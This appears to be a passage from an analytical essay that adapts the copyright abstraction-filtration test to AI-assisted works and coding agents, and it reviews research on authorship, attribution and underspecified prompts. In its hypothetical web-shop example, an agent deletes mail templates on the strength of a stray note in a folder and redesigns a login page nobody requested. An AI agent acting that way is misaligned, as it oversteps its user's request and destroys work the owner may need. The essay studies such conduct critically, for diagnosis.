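Skaist's main argument for the new filter is that if two works resemble each other only in the parts that AI supplied, the resemblance does not tend to show that anyone copied human expression. This is similar to Walker's reason for disregarding efficient structures, and it is persuasive where a model would probably give many users the same thing. It is less persuasive for unusual material. If a long and odd paragraph that a model wrote for one book turns up in a rival book, it is evidence of copying even though nobody owns it, as the constants were in Gates Rubber. A court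 using Skaist's test should therefore probably follow Ebel's advice and compare the whole works first.

Skaist expects the older filters to matter less for AI-assisted works than for software, because most of these works are not functional the way programs are. He also expects the new filter to leave these works with thinner protection than ordinary books. He is unsure how much protection they need, since people might keep making them without any.

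Separating human choices from the AI's is harder when several people are involved. Suppose a novelist gives an editor nonexclusive permission to run a manuscript through an AI system. If the editor adds nothing of their own, Skaist thinks the editor owns no part of the result, however much the system changed. If the editor does add something, the court must separate the two people's contributions from each other as well as from the AI's, unless they intended a joint work.

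### An outline before and after ChatGPT

Skaist tried the method on an outline he had drafted for a book about preparing patent applications and getting them through the Patent Office. The outline fills about 45 pages in print. In March 2025 he asked ChatGPT to reorganize it and make it "more logical in organization, more cogent and more crisp". ChatGPT's version fills about five pages and has six main headings.

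Skaist filtered the new version by picking out two passages under each heading that he considered nearly the same as in his draft, and he attributed them to human creativity. These are the passages a court would compare with a rival's outline at one level of abstraction. He calls the illustration incomplete, and it covers only that level.

His two versions show why the other levels matter. The draft has a note to distinguish patents from "real property, personal property and other IP". In ChatGPT's version, the line begins with the label "Definition & Distinctions", and "distinguish" has become "differentiating". Skaist keeps the whole line as human work, although ChatGPT wrote some of its words. A fuller analysis might look like this:

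| Level | What ChatGPT did | Whose choice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Kept it | Skaist's, but an unprotected idea |
| Topics | Largely kept them and cut most of the detail | Mostly Skaist's; ChatGPT decided what to cut |
| Grouping and order | Kept the broad order, but moved some topics, such as priority claims, to other parts | Mixed |
| Wording | Shortened and rephrased the notes and added labels | Mixed |

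Skaist asked for a more logical organization but did not specify which topics should move, so ChatGPT made those decisions. A rival who copied only the new grouping would have taken mostly ChatGPT's work. Skaist selected the topics, however, and a rival who copied them in different words would have taken that selection, which may be protectable.

This is about as easy as such a case can be. A complete human draft existed before the model was used, and there was one prompt and one output. The model rearranged and shortened text, so anyone can trace most of its output to the draft. The person doing the sorting had also written the draft. Even so, human and machine wording are mixed within single lines. Skaist concludes only that the example makes filtering look plausible, and says that images, videos and songs still need evaluating.

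### Cooper's objection

Zachary Cooper argues in *The AI Authorship Distraction* that filtering will often be impossible. As Skaist reports the argument, it may be impossible to identify the AI's part of a work, or to tell several human authors' parts apart. Cooper concludes that copyright should not distinguish works made with generative AI from works made without it. Robert Denicola argued in 2016 that if the law treated users as the authors of what their computers generate, nobody would have to pursue an "elusive distinction" between assistance and generation.

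Skaist concedes that merely tracking which content came from AI "may be a herculean challenge", and he doubts that ordinary federal courts are equipped for it, given the Altai trial judge's mistake about which program to filter. He considers a specialized appeals court, as in patent law, but warns that it might not be enough, because appeals courts still often reverse trial judges on what a patent covers. He also wonders whether AI could do the analysis.

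Cooper's objection combines two problems. The human's and the machine's contributions may have been distinct but left no record, or there may be a complete record that still doesn't separate them. Two hypothetical examples, a picture and a piece of code, show how much each problem matters.

An artist uses hundreds of prompts to make a picture of a ballroom with an image model. After the fortieth prompt, the picture has a huge round window that the artist didn't request. The artist likes it and asks for a round window in every later prompt. Someone who saw only the last prompt and the final picture would conclude that the window was the artist's idea. The full history shows that the model introduced it and the artist adopted it.

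The history shows where the window came from, but it doesn't settle whether the artist is its author. In Alfred Bell v. Catalda (1951), which Huang and colleagues discuss, an appeals court said that an artist may adopt an accidental variation as their own, even one caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder. By that reasoning, the artist might own the window. The Office's treatment of Midjourney images suggests the opposite. Both sides could therefore agree on every fact about the window and still disagree about which rule to apply.

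Fine details are easier to attribute. If no prompt mentioned the pattern on the ballroom floor and the artist never edited it, the model supplied the pattern, however many rounds of prompting there were.

The code for the web shop's password-reset page goes through several revisions. The agent initially sets the reset links to expire after 60 minutes. The user asks for a shorter time, and the agent changes it to 20. The user then opens the file and changes it to 15. A week later, the user complains that the code is hard to follow, so the agent rewrites the file, moves the 15 into a separate settings file and gives it a new name.

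Programmers keep such histories in version control, software that stores each revision and can show who last changed every line. Here it would credit the agent with the line containing the 15, because the agent wrote the version that survives. That is right about the name and the location but wrong about the number. An analyst who reads the earlier revisions and considers each level separately can recover most of the facts:

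- The agent first set a time limit.
- The user chose 15 minutes.
- The user asked for clearer code.
- The agent decided what clearer code would look like.

Much of what seems inseparable in the finished file can be separated this way, because the person and the model were deciding things at different levels. Code also needs a category, hardly needed for the picture, for features that neither the user nor the agent chose. If any safe reset link has to expire, neither of them chose to have a time limit at all. The older filters for efficiency and outside constraints should remove that feature before anyone asks whether a human or a machine was responsible for it.

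Some elements will still be hard to attribute to the user or the agent alone. Suppose the two go through ten versions of the order in which the page runs its security checks, and each version keeps part of the previous one and answers an objection to the rest. The final order depends on both of them, and it may have no smaller part that belongs to only one. A perfect log would not change this. Cooper is right about such elements, but the others can still be sorted, and an analyst can label the inseparable ones as joint instead of forcing a decision.

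Copyright law has not settled who loses when nobody can separate the human's contributions from the AI's. Skaist compares such works to useful objects like lamps, whose decorative features have copyright only if one can identify them separately from the object's function. If courts followed this analogy, authors would lose protection for whatever they could not separate from the AI's work. Molly Stech, whom Skaist quotes, concludes that, in practice, human authors must keep track of what they originated.

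### Control, abstraction and predictability

Huang and colleagues propose that creative software keep that record. They start from the Copyright Office's refusals, which often depend on whether the artist could predict the output, and connect them with Hand's series of abstractions. A request for "a picture" is at the most abstract end, and the model and its training data supply everything expressive. A prompt that fixes the position of each cloud is near the concrete end, and its writer has good reason to expect those clouds. The writer's claim to authorship grows stronger as the instructions become more concrete and the output more predictable. The claim can also vary within one picture, because whatever the prompt leaves out remains unpredictable.

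They find that the Office uses "predictable" to mean either that the same prompt and settings always give the same output or that the artist can foresee the output. A model that repeats its output exactly can still surprise the artist the first time, while a model with a lot of randomness may only produce pictures within the range the artist expected. The Office was describing the model when it wrote that no prompt guarantees a particular picture from Midjourney, and describing users when it wrote that they cannot predict the result.

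Being able to foresee an output is closer to controlling it than being able to repeat it is. Huang and colleagues suggest that artists could strengthen their claims by lowering the model's "temperature", which sets how random its output is. At a lower temperature, "draw a cat" might produce the most generic resting cat, which the artist could have foreseen. But that cat is still the model's default rather than the artist's choice, and lowering the temperature has only removed the variation between runs. It might also be too ordinary for copyright protection, like the alphabetical telephone directory in Feist.

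Predicting a result accurately does not prove that the artist controlled it. After trying the same vague prompt fifty times, an artist may know that the picture will be sunny without having wanted sun. Huang and colleagues accept that anticipating a result differs from conceiving it, but they treat anticipation as evidence that the artist had a vision. The clap-of-thunder example in Alfred Bell shows that an author also need not have anticipated every detail.

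They recommend that software save the following as the work proceeds, because it is often too late to reconstruct them afterward:

- every prompt and intermediate version, including branches the artist abandoned
- the artist's own sketches, plans and edits
- the randomness settings, and whether the model returned a likely or an unlikely output
- how specific each prompt was

If computing power allows, the software could also estimate how widely the possible outputs varied, which comes close to an information-theoretic measure of the human contribution. It could also interrupt when a feature is about to add something random and ask the artist to decide. Huang and colleagues propose this design but do not report building or testing such a tool. The Office has not said it would accept the records.

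The records would resolve much of the question about Allen, because they would show whether the 600 prompts moved steadily toward one picture or changed direction whenever Midjourney produced something attractive. They would not show what an artist had in mind but never wrote down. A rough sketch dated before the first prompt could be better evidence of what the artist intended than all the prompts together.

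## Adapting the court test to what an agent produces

An agent usually leaves a fuller record than an image generator does, because the software around it logs each step. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical log as a sequence of tool calls and intermediate messages, which is detailed but gives little sense of what each step was for. The web shop's log might show the command that deleted the old mail templates, but not whether it resulted from the user's request, a file the agent had read or the model's own habits.

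An analyst can use the three steps of the court test to sort such a record. The version below is new and combines the courts' steps with pieces of recent research on agents. No court or research group has adopted it or tested it as a whole. Walker expected the test to need changes, and his opinion for the Second Circuit in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992) lets trial courts modify it when a technology prevents them from applying the steps literally. But he was thinking of future copyright cases, so a version for agents needs its own justification.

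### Five levels of description

In the first step, the analyst describes the agent's work at five levels, from the most general to the most specific.

| Level | What it describes | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the work is for | Customers who forget their password can get back into their accounts |
| Plan | The main steps, and the parts of the shop they affect | Add a page, email a link, check the link, save the new password, leave the checkout alone |
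| Means | The tools, services and components | The mail service, the framework, the library |
| Parameters | The settings | Links expire after 60 minutes |
| Exact wording or commands | The text, code and commands themselves | The sentences on the page; the command that deleted the templates |

The levels follow the six that Ebel listed for programs, with two changes. They omit object code, because nobody gives an agent instructions at that level. They cover actions as well as the finished product, because a deleted file leaves nothing in the finished code for an analyst to describe.

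Ebel advised courts to describe a program's main purpose as specifically as they can without technical terms, and the same advice helps when describing the goal. "Improve the shop" is too general because it would cover almost anything, including the redesign of the login page. "Store reset tokens in a table" is too technical because it assumes one way of reaching the goal.

An analyst who reads only the changed code will see the lower-level choices and may miss choices about the plan. *Atlas* (2026) found that researchers who hand long tasks to agents struggled to connect the agents' decisions with their own research goals. They struggled with the direction of the research as well as the implementation details. One participant described "forks in the road" where the agent could have made five different decisions and picked one.

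The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the work. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable rule. Its programming assistant, Aporia, asks the programmer yes-or-no design questions and stores each answer as a separate decision. Each decision must be small enough to understand at a glance and concrete enough to check with a test.

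They illustrate the benefit with a programmer who is building a website for reviewing conference papers. An ordinary planning agent writes, somewhere in a long plan, that authors should not learn who reviewed their papers. The programmer accepts the plan without noticing that reviewers will still see the authors' names. If the plan listed the two kinds of anonymity as separate elements, the programmer could more easily see that the agent had chosen only one.

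### Six possible sources

In the second step, the analyst assigns each element, at each level, to a source.

| Source | When it applies | Nearest filter in court |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A principal's instruction names the element | None |
| Implied | The instruction would make no sense, or would fail, without it | None |
| Dictated | Every workable result in this environment would contain it | Efficiency and outside constraints |
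| Other material | The agent took it from a file, web page or message that is not a principal's instruction | Public domain |
| Default | The agent supplies it in nearly every run | Stock material and accepted practice |
| Run variation | It changes from run to run | None |

The principal specified the elements that are stated or implied. The agent filled in those that come from other material, defaults or variation between runs. It helps to check the sources in this order because stated and implied elements, like defaults, appear in nearly every run, so frequency alone cannot identify a default.

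An element is implied if it follows from what the instruction means, and dictated if it follows from facts about the task or the environment. The requirement that the new password work on the login page is implied. The user never stated it, but a page that set a useless password would not be a password-reset page. The framework is dictated because the reason for using it is a fact about the server.

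"Dictated" has a stricter meaning here than in court. Walker's efficiency filter can remove a structure even when a programmer had two practical options, but an agent that picks one of two workable options has still made a choice. Some of the outside constraints on Walker's list, the computer's specifications and compatibility with other programs, can leave an agent no alternative. Widely accepted programming practices, also on the list, only make one option likely, so they usually produce defaults.

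To show that an element came from other material, an analyst needs to know what the agent would have done without that material. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison on a narrower problem, testing whether a user's comment leaks into a document pasted alongside it. The scoring program counts a trace of the comment only if it appears in the document the model returns and is absent from a matched run without the comment. This excludes anything the original document or the model would have contributed anyway. To catch paraphrases as well as exact copies, the program checks for the exact words, then for the same content words in any order, then for a sentence that implies the same idea. An analyst could test the influence of a file the agent read by comparing runs with and without it, although two runs may also differ by chance.

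### Comparing the result with what the user wanted

In the third step, the analyst compares specified elements with the instruction, and filled-in elements with what the principal would accept. For an element dictated by a constraint, the analyst checks whether the constraint was real, since the agent may have assumed, for example, that the server could run only one framework. The analyst also checks the instruction for requests that match no element, because the list of elements leaves out anything the agent failed to do.

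Classifying the ten elements of the web shop requires some further assumptions:

- The system prompt does not mention libraries, and the server can run only the current framework.
- In twenty runs on fresh copies of the shop, the agent nearly always chooses 60 minutes, a separate token table and the same library. The tone keeps changing, and the login page gets a new design in only three runs.
- The template folder contains an old note from a former developer: "Delete these after the switch to the new mail service." When somebody removes the note and repeats the task, the agent leaves the templates alone.

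| Element | Level | Source | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Password-reset page | Goal | Stated | Matches the request |
| 2. Existing mail service | Means | Stated | Matches the request |
| 3. Checkout unchanged | Plan | Stated | Matches, whether "checkout" means the files or what customers see |
| 4. Token table | Plan and means | Dictated in part, default in part | Probably acceptable |
| 5. Existing framework | Means | Dictated | The constraint was real |
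| 6. Expiry after 60 minutes | Parameters | Default | Unacceptable if the company has a 15-minute rule |
| 7. Cheerful tone | Exact wording | Run variation | Probably acceptable |
| 8. New library | Means | Default | Uncertain, since someone will have to maintain it |
| 9. New login design | Plan | Run variation | Probably unacceptable as a change nobody requested |
| 10. Deleted mail templates | Plan | Other material | Unacceptable if the shop still needs them |

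None of the ten is purely implied, but dividing the work more finely would reveal some that are, such as the new password working at login.

Two elements with the same source can have different results in the comparison. The cheerful tone and the new login design both come from run variation, but only the design is likely to annoy the user. A label can also leave out part of the cause. The developer's note led to the deletion of the templates, but only because the agent treated an old note from a stranger as a reason to delete files.

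### Whether the choice of levels decides the result

The token table has two labels in the classification. The shop must be able to tell a valid reset link from a forged one, so every working version needs something to check the link against, and that part is dictated. The separate table is filled in, because the agent could have put the codes in the existing customer table, or signed each link with a secret key and stored no codes.

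Suppose the user complains that the agent changed the structure of the database without asking, and the company behind the tool replies that any reset page needs a way to recognize valid links. Both are right, because they are describing the table at different levels of detail. This looks like a serious weakness, and critics of the court test have made a similar complaint. People can excuse the agent by describing its work so generally that all of it seems necessary, or blame it by adding detail until all of it seems to be the agent's doing.

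The best reply starts from a series of descriptions of the same element, with the number of runs out of twenty in which each is true:

1. The shop can recognize a valid link (20 runs, dictated).
2. It stores a code for each link (19 runs, default).
3. The codes have a table of their own (18 runs, default).
4. The table's name is "password_resets" (9 runs, run variation).

Each description after the first implies the one before it. A shop with a table of that name has a separate table for the codes, and a shop with such a table stores the codes. Anything that forces a specific description therefore forces the more general ones too. If the server required a separate table, it would also require the shop to store codes, but it could require the shop to store codes without requiring a separate table. Once an element stops being dictated at some point down the list, it is not dictated anywhere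 below that point. The same is true of specified content. Similarly, a general feature appears in at least as many runs as any specific version of it.

The choice of levels therefore affects how precisely the analyst can locate the point where the agent began to choose, but not where that point is. The analyst can report that the task dictated a way to recognize valid links and that the agent filled in everything more specific. The user is complaining about the separate table, so the company cannot answer by pointing to the more general need.

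This reply does not work for totals. Anyone who splits one filled-in element into five can lower the share of the work that counts as specified by the user, even though the agent did nothing different.

The test also works only when the descriptions form a single series from specific to general. "The checkout" can mean a folder of files or the pages customers see when they pay, and neither is a more general version of the other. To prevent disputes over which meaning applies, Meng and colleagues propose that the people involved agree in advance on a vocabulary for what users observe the software doing, and write the agent's rules in that vocabulary. In their example, a research agent may commit a change to the code only if it has already formed a hypothesis that supports the change. A reviewer can then match each action in the log with the rule that permitted it, or see that no rule did.

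For the shop, the vocabulary might define the checkout as everything shoppers see between the basket and the receipt. Meng and colleagues applied their approach to three automated research projects and drew only modest conclusions, because the cases were small and each needed its own rules. Few users would write such definitions for a single request, but the company that makes a shop-building tool could write them once for all its users.

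Even when a dispute is about the plan, an analyst needs access to the lower levels. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested language models as judges of about 2,200 recorded agent runs and pairs of runs. Each judge saw the original record and versions of the same run with some of the detail hidden. They measured how often a correct verdict became wrong or unusable:

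| What the judge saw | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| Several small operations shown as one larger action | 31.0% |
| A subtask shown only as a handoff and a result | 30.9% |
| A marker in place of part of the earlier history | 20.3% |

Restoring the hidden detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. The judges were deciding questions such as whether a step was correct or safe, not where an element came from. The shortened records also withheld evidence, whereas an analyst using the five levels can look at all of them. The percentages are therefore not error rates for the adapted test, but they are a good reason to keep the individual commands when summarizing a run as a plan.

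When the judges failed, those that answered directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while those that first had to identify their evidence more often gave no verdict. An analyst should also be able to label an element "unknown" when the record cannot show where it came from, since that is better than guessing.

### Where the analogy with copyright fails

Courts discard the elements they filter out, though they may still use them as evidence that copying took place. Someone repairing an agent's work needs every category, because a bad default and a misleading note in a folder require different fixes. The second step therefore sorts elements without removing any. This takes more work than filtering, because a court can stop once one filter excludes an element, while an analyst has to keep checking in case the element has two sources.

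Suppose the user had asked for links that expire after 60 minutes. The expiry time would match the instruction, but the agent might have chosen 60 minutes anyway, so the match would be weak evidence that it follows instructions. Courts face a related problem when two programs are similar. Ebel notes that a defendant can answer evidence of copying with evidence that they created their program independently.

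Courts also set stock material aside, but someone studying an agent may be looking for standard techniques, because they are often the model's defaults.

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, show how close the two ideas are. They measure how original a picture is by comparing it with what an image model usually produces for a given prompt. If *c* is the picture, *x* the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ the pictures the model makes from it, the estimate is the average distance between *c* and those pictures:

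originality of *c* given *x* ≈ [*d*(*c*, *y*₁) + … + *d*(*c*, *y*ₙ)] / *n*

A low score means the picture is generic and close to the model's default for that prompt. Copyright protects generic pictures weakly, if at all. The score depends on how much the prompt specifies. A picture of Nintendo's Mario scored as more original when measured against the prompt "a mustachioed character" than against one that also listed the red hat, blue overalls and white gloves. Similarly, the same choice by an agent may look distinctive after a vague request and routine after a detailed one.

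But a model's default need not be stock material outside the model. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that their image model strongly associated the phrase "Italian plumber" with Mario, a distinctive video game character. A coding model could likewise have a strong habit of using a library that few programmers choose. To find out whether the shop's new library is a default, an analyst has to study the agent, because a survey of programmers would show only what programmers choose.

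Unlike a stock scene, a default can also have an identifiable origin. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the production of AI outputs into eight stages, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, deployment and alignment. Companies make decisions at each stage that affect what the model produces. Somebody decided how to train the model that defaults to 60 minutes, even though nobody at the company may have chosen that number.

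The third step, comparison, differs most from its counterpart in court. A court compares two finished works to decide whether the defendant took too much. An analyst has only one finished result and must compare it with the user's intention, which may exist only in the user's head or may not exist yet. For elements the agent filled in, the analyst must either ask the user or predict what the user would accept.

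Aporia reduces this problem by putting parts of the programmer's intention in writing. After the programmer answers a design question, the tool generates tests that check the finished code against the answer. Kasibatla and colleagues had 14 programmers add features to existing software, using both Aporia and a more conventional planning agent. The programmers' understanding of the result matched the code more closely when they used Aporia. The tests cover only decisions that the tool or the programmer raised, so if neither mentions the old mail templates, no test will protect them.

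Asking about everything is not a solution either. Kasibatla and colleagues note that users of Pail, an earlier tool that also identifies decisions a model has made implicitly, struggled with too much information. An analyst could ask the web shop's user about only four of the ten elements: the expiry time, the library, the login page and the deleted templates.

An analyst can have an agent repeat a small task many times in an afternoon, but nobody can make a human author write the same program again under the same conditions. The court therefore could not test Walker's prediction that independent programmers might arrive at the same efficient design. Altai's rewrite of OSCAR came fairly close to a second run, but it was slow and happened only once.

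However, a rerun needs the same starting conditions, so the analyst must restore the shop to its earlier state and use the same model, scaffold and instructions. If the company has since updated the model, or a web page the agent read has changed, repeated runs show what the agent does now, which may differ from what it did in the original run.

The boundary also serves a different purpose. In copyright, a judge decides how much one author may own and how much everyone else may use, so the line depends partly on policy. The adapted test does not allocate property, and some of its questions are factual, such as whether the server could run another framework or how often the model chooses 60 minutes. This removes some of the uncertainty that Hand considered permanent. Someone must still judge what the user's words imply and what the user would accept.

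### CopyJudge, an automated version for pictures

Sorting elements by hand would be slow when an agent has worked for hours. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) automates the court's three steps for pictures. It compares an AI-generated picture with a copyrighted one using vision-language models, which can process both images and text. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

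The system works as follows:

1. One model breaks both pictures down into components such as composition, theme, color and texture.
2. Another removes what copyright probably does not protect, such as generic concepts, common patterns and material in the public domain.
3. Three models score the similarity of the pictures from 0 to 1 on the basis of what remains, and give their confidence and reasons. They see one another's answers and can revise their own, for up to five rounds.
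4. A final model combines their answers into one score. A score above a chosen threshold counts as infringement.

CopyJudge also gives the scoring models examples that people have already scored. It filters both pictures, whereas the court in Altai wanted only the plaintiff's work filtered.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on three sets of pictures. The largest, D-Rep, has 4,000 test pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as infringement. The other two sets have 60 pictures each, based on famous cartoon characters and artworks, and the researchers selected them by hand so that half infringed. The table compares CopyJudge with PDF-Emb, a copy detector trained on 36,000 pairs from D-Rep.

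| Test set | CopyJudge accuracy | PDF-Emb accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| D-Rep | 75.67% | 79.90% |
| Cartoon characters | 91.67% | 61.67% |
| Artworks | 93.33% | 81.67% |

CopyJudge clearly handles unfamiliar kinds of picture better than PDF-Emb. Its result on D-Rep is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "no infringement" would probably be right about 73% of the time. Some simple methods that seem to have flagged almost every pair were right about 27% of the time, which suggests that only about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing.

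On a sample of 200 D-Rep pairs, adding the court's steps to a single model raised its accuracy modestly, from 73.7% to 76.5%. Showing the model a few human-scored examples instead raised accuracy by the same amount. The complete system reached 78.5%.

One of the failures shows that a model can identify stock material and still not discount it. People rated the similarity of two pictures of colorful streets with similar buildings at 1, but CopyJudge gave them a 4, even though its explanation described the street as a common cultural scene that made infringement less likely.

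Liu and colleagues measured accuracy against human similarity ratings and their own selection of infringing pictures, none of which a court had ruled on. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable limit in its automated scoring of similarity under EU copyright law. The researchers designed the test pairs themselves as clear examples of different degrees of similarity, so the results do not show that a lawyer or court would agree with the scores. The model was more reliable at recognizing very high or very low similarity than at deciding borderline cases. The elements an agent fills in are often borderline in a different way, as the shop's new library is.

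CopyJudge leaves the main questions about agents open. It examines finished pictures, not actions such as deleting a file, and it compares one work with another rather than with what somebody wanted. It also discards the material it filters out. The adapted test consists mostly of this kind of sorting, but CopyJudge's experiments checked only the final verdict, so nobody knows how often its filter removed the right things.

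A proper trial for agents would need runs in which the researchers know where each element came from. They could put a rule about libraries in the system prompt, leave a misleading note in a folder that could lead the agent to delete files, and set up a server that runs only one framework. They could then check whether a model traces the library, the deleted files and the framework to the right sources.

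## Defaults and gap-filling

The web shop's user never mentioned an expiry time, a library, the login page or the old mail templates. Whether the agent should have filled these gaps or asked depends partly on why the user didn't mention them.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as omitting essential requirements from a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible. The word "essential" narrows the definition a good deal. For example, the user did not name the token table either, but hardly anyone would call that an omission.

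Linguists use "underspecified" more broadly. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) calls a sentence underspecified when its words do not convey the whole message, and treats ambiguity as one form of this. "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" is ambiguous because it has two readings. "Don't spend too much" has one reading but leaves out what not to spend. In the web shop, "the checkout" is ambiguous, while the expiry time is missing. An agent that notices an ambiguity can ask which reading is right, but it may not notice that a requirement is missing.

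### Four reasons for saying nothing

A user may leave a point open because they don't care about it, think it is obvious, have not thought of it, or cannot put it into words. These reasons overlap with the three kinds of gap that Ram and colleagues found in their review of interactive AI systems, and each suggests a different way to close the gap.

| Why the user said nothing | Kind of gap | A way to close it |
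|---|---|---|
| Does not care | Underconstrained | Choose something reasonable and let the user change it |
| Thinks it is obvious | Underexpressed | State the assumption and let the user correct it |
| Has not thought of it | Indeterminate, or underconstrained if the user turns out not to mind | Show some options or ask open questions |
| Cannot put it into words | Underexpressed | Offer a short list or ask for an example |

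The table splits the underexpressed gap into two types because a user who thinks the answer is obvious can give it as soon as they are asked, but a user who lacks the words for it cannot.

Ram and colleagues call the method for users who don't care "default and edit". Their examples include Sonora, which builds three-dimensional soundscapes from spoken commands. If the user asks for a sound without giving its volume or position, Sonora picks both and the user adjusts them. This works when the user will notice the choice and can reverse it. Neither condition is certain for the deleted mail templates, since the shop's owner may notice the loss only when an order confirmation fails, and there may be no copy. A default can also look right but miss what the user meant. The review left out systems for monitoring and operational control and focused on tasks such as writing, coding and design, where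 a bad choice is often easy to undo.

Ram and colleagues distinguish diagnostic questions, which narrow down an answer the user already has, from exploratory ones, which help the user form an answer. "How long should the links last?" is a good question for someone whose company has a 15-minute rule, but someone who has never considered the matter may just name a number. With that user, the agent would do better to explain that links that expire sooner are safer and longer-lasting ones are more convenient, and then discuss what the shop's customers need.

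People can often recognize what they want even when they cannot describe it. Gensors, another system in the review, monitors for conditions that a user defines. A parent who cannot say exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" can supply example pictures instead. The shop's user could similarly point to an existing page with the right tone. Choosing from a short list of options is quicker, but the list may not contain the answer the user has in mind. If the user has no answer yet, the options also influence their preference, so a different list could have led to a different one.

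An agent seldom knows which of the four reasons applies. Ram and colleagues found that most systems use a single method throughout, and they suggest that a system should estimate how settled the user's intention is and switch methods as that estimate changes.

### How often models guess right

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet unstated requirements when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, brainstorming by GPT-4o and the mistakes of smaller models, and human annotators helped select the important ones. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 and omitted the rest, rotating them so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Scripts and a language model checked the answers against the full list, and a human reviewer agreed with the language model's verdicts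 95.6% of the time.

The three models in the main comparison were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini. On average, they met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt omitted it, and the largest drop was 93.1%. However, in 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. A case here is one requirement tested with a particular model and prompt, so this does not mean that models can reliably guess 41.1% of what people want. The rate varied widely with the kind of requirement:

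| Kind of requirement | Unstated cases met at least 98% of the time |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |

The figure for format is uncertain because only five of the 60 requirements concerned format. The figure for conditional requirements, such as warning travelers about bad weather, is based on 24 requirements and may be too high. The checking model had instructions to count a requirement as met whenever its condition did not apply, which should have made conditional requirements easier to pass.

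Developers also seem to specify the wrong things in their prompts. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without seeing them, so developers were often asking for things the models would have done anyway. Only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional, which is the kind models tended to miss.

Conditional requirements are hard for people to discover, too. Yang and colleagues estimate how many outputs someone must inspect to find a missing requirement. If *r* is the chance that the requirement applies to an output, *v* the chance that the model then violates it and *n* the chance that the reader notices, the number of outputs needed to find it with probability *s* is

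*N* = log(1 − *s*) / log(1 − *r* × *v* × *n*)

Suppose one in five of the shop's customers signs in through another company's account and has no password to reset, and the new page mishandles half their requests. The user would have to check about 29 reset requests to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. If the user recognizes the problem only half the time, the number rises to about 59. These figures assume that the requests are independent.

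### Model updates and longer prompts

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so when it is updated. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, and found that compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, nearly double the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. Results for unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much between slightly different prompts as results for stated ones.

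A principal can leave fewer gaps by stating more requirements, but models can then follow them less reliably. The models tested met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one. With 19 per prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as explaining code to a beginner and describing its error handling. Others were met less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

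Yang and colleagues got better results by choosing which requirements to state. One of their programs tried different subsets of the requirements and kept the ones that most improved the output. It raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. Another program, which rewrote the prompts using feedback on each requirement, raised accuracy by 5.8%. Yang and colleagues also tried both programs on a coding agent that built websites from a prompt with 25 requirements. The agent met 44.1% of them with the original prompt, 47.4% with the shorter one and 53.5% with the rewritten one.

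The models in the main experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on the models of late 2026, so the rates are probably out of date. o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the three, already guessed the most (44.7%), and newer models can probably follow longer lists. The choice of task also makes a large difference. In extra tests on health advice and lesson planning, the share of unstated cases that models met fell to 25.1%. In those tests, large drops after updates were again more common for unstated requirements (4.3%) than for stated ones (2.3%). Yang and colleagues report that their findings held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025.

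Defaults change between model versions. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the new model writes more concisely by default, and that OpenAI suggests developers revisit prompts that tell it to be concise. An instruction that corrected an older model's wordiness might now make the answers too short.

### Defaults that developers publish

Some defaults emerge from training, and others begin as written policy. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun publishing descriptions of how their models should behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

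OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 but left most of the rules as defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Firm limits remain where OpenAI thinks people need protection. According to Mowshowitz, a user can override a "user-level" principle only by explicit instruction, while context alone can override a "guideline". OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level.

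Anthropic has a similar arrangement in Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude. A few hard constraints apply regardless of instructions. Operators can adjust most other behavior within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it within the operator's limits.

A published default states what a developer wants, but the model may do something else. Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released tests that measure how well models follow it (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). A model may also keep a habit after the developer drops the rule that described it. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance in the October revision. If GPT keeps writing in the old style, that style is still a default but is no longer published.

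### Whether a published default counts as specified

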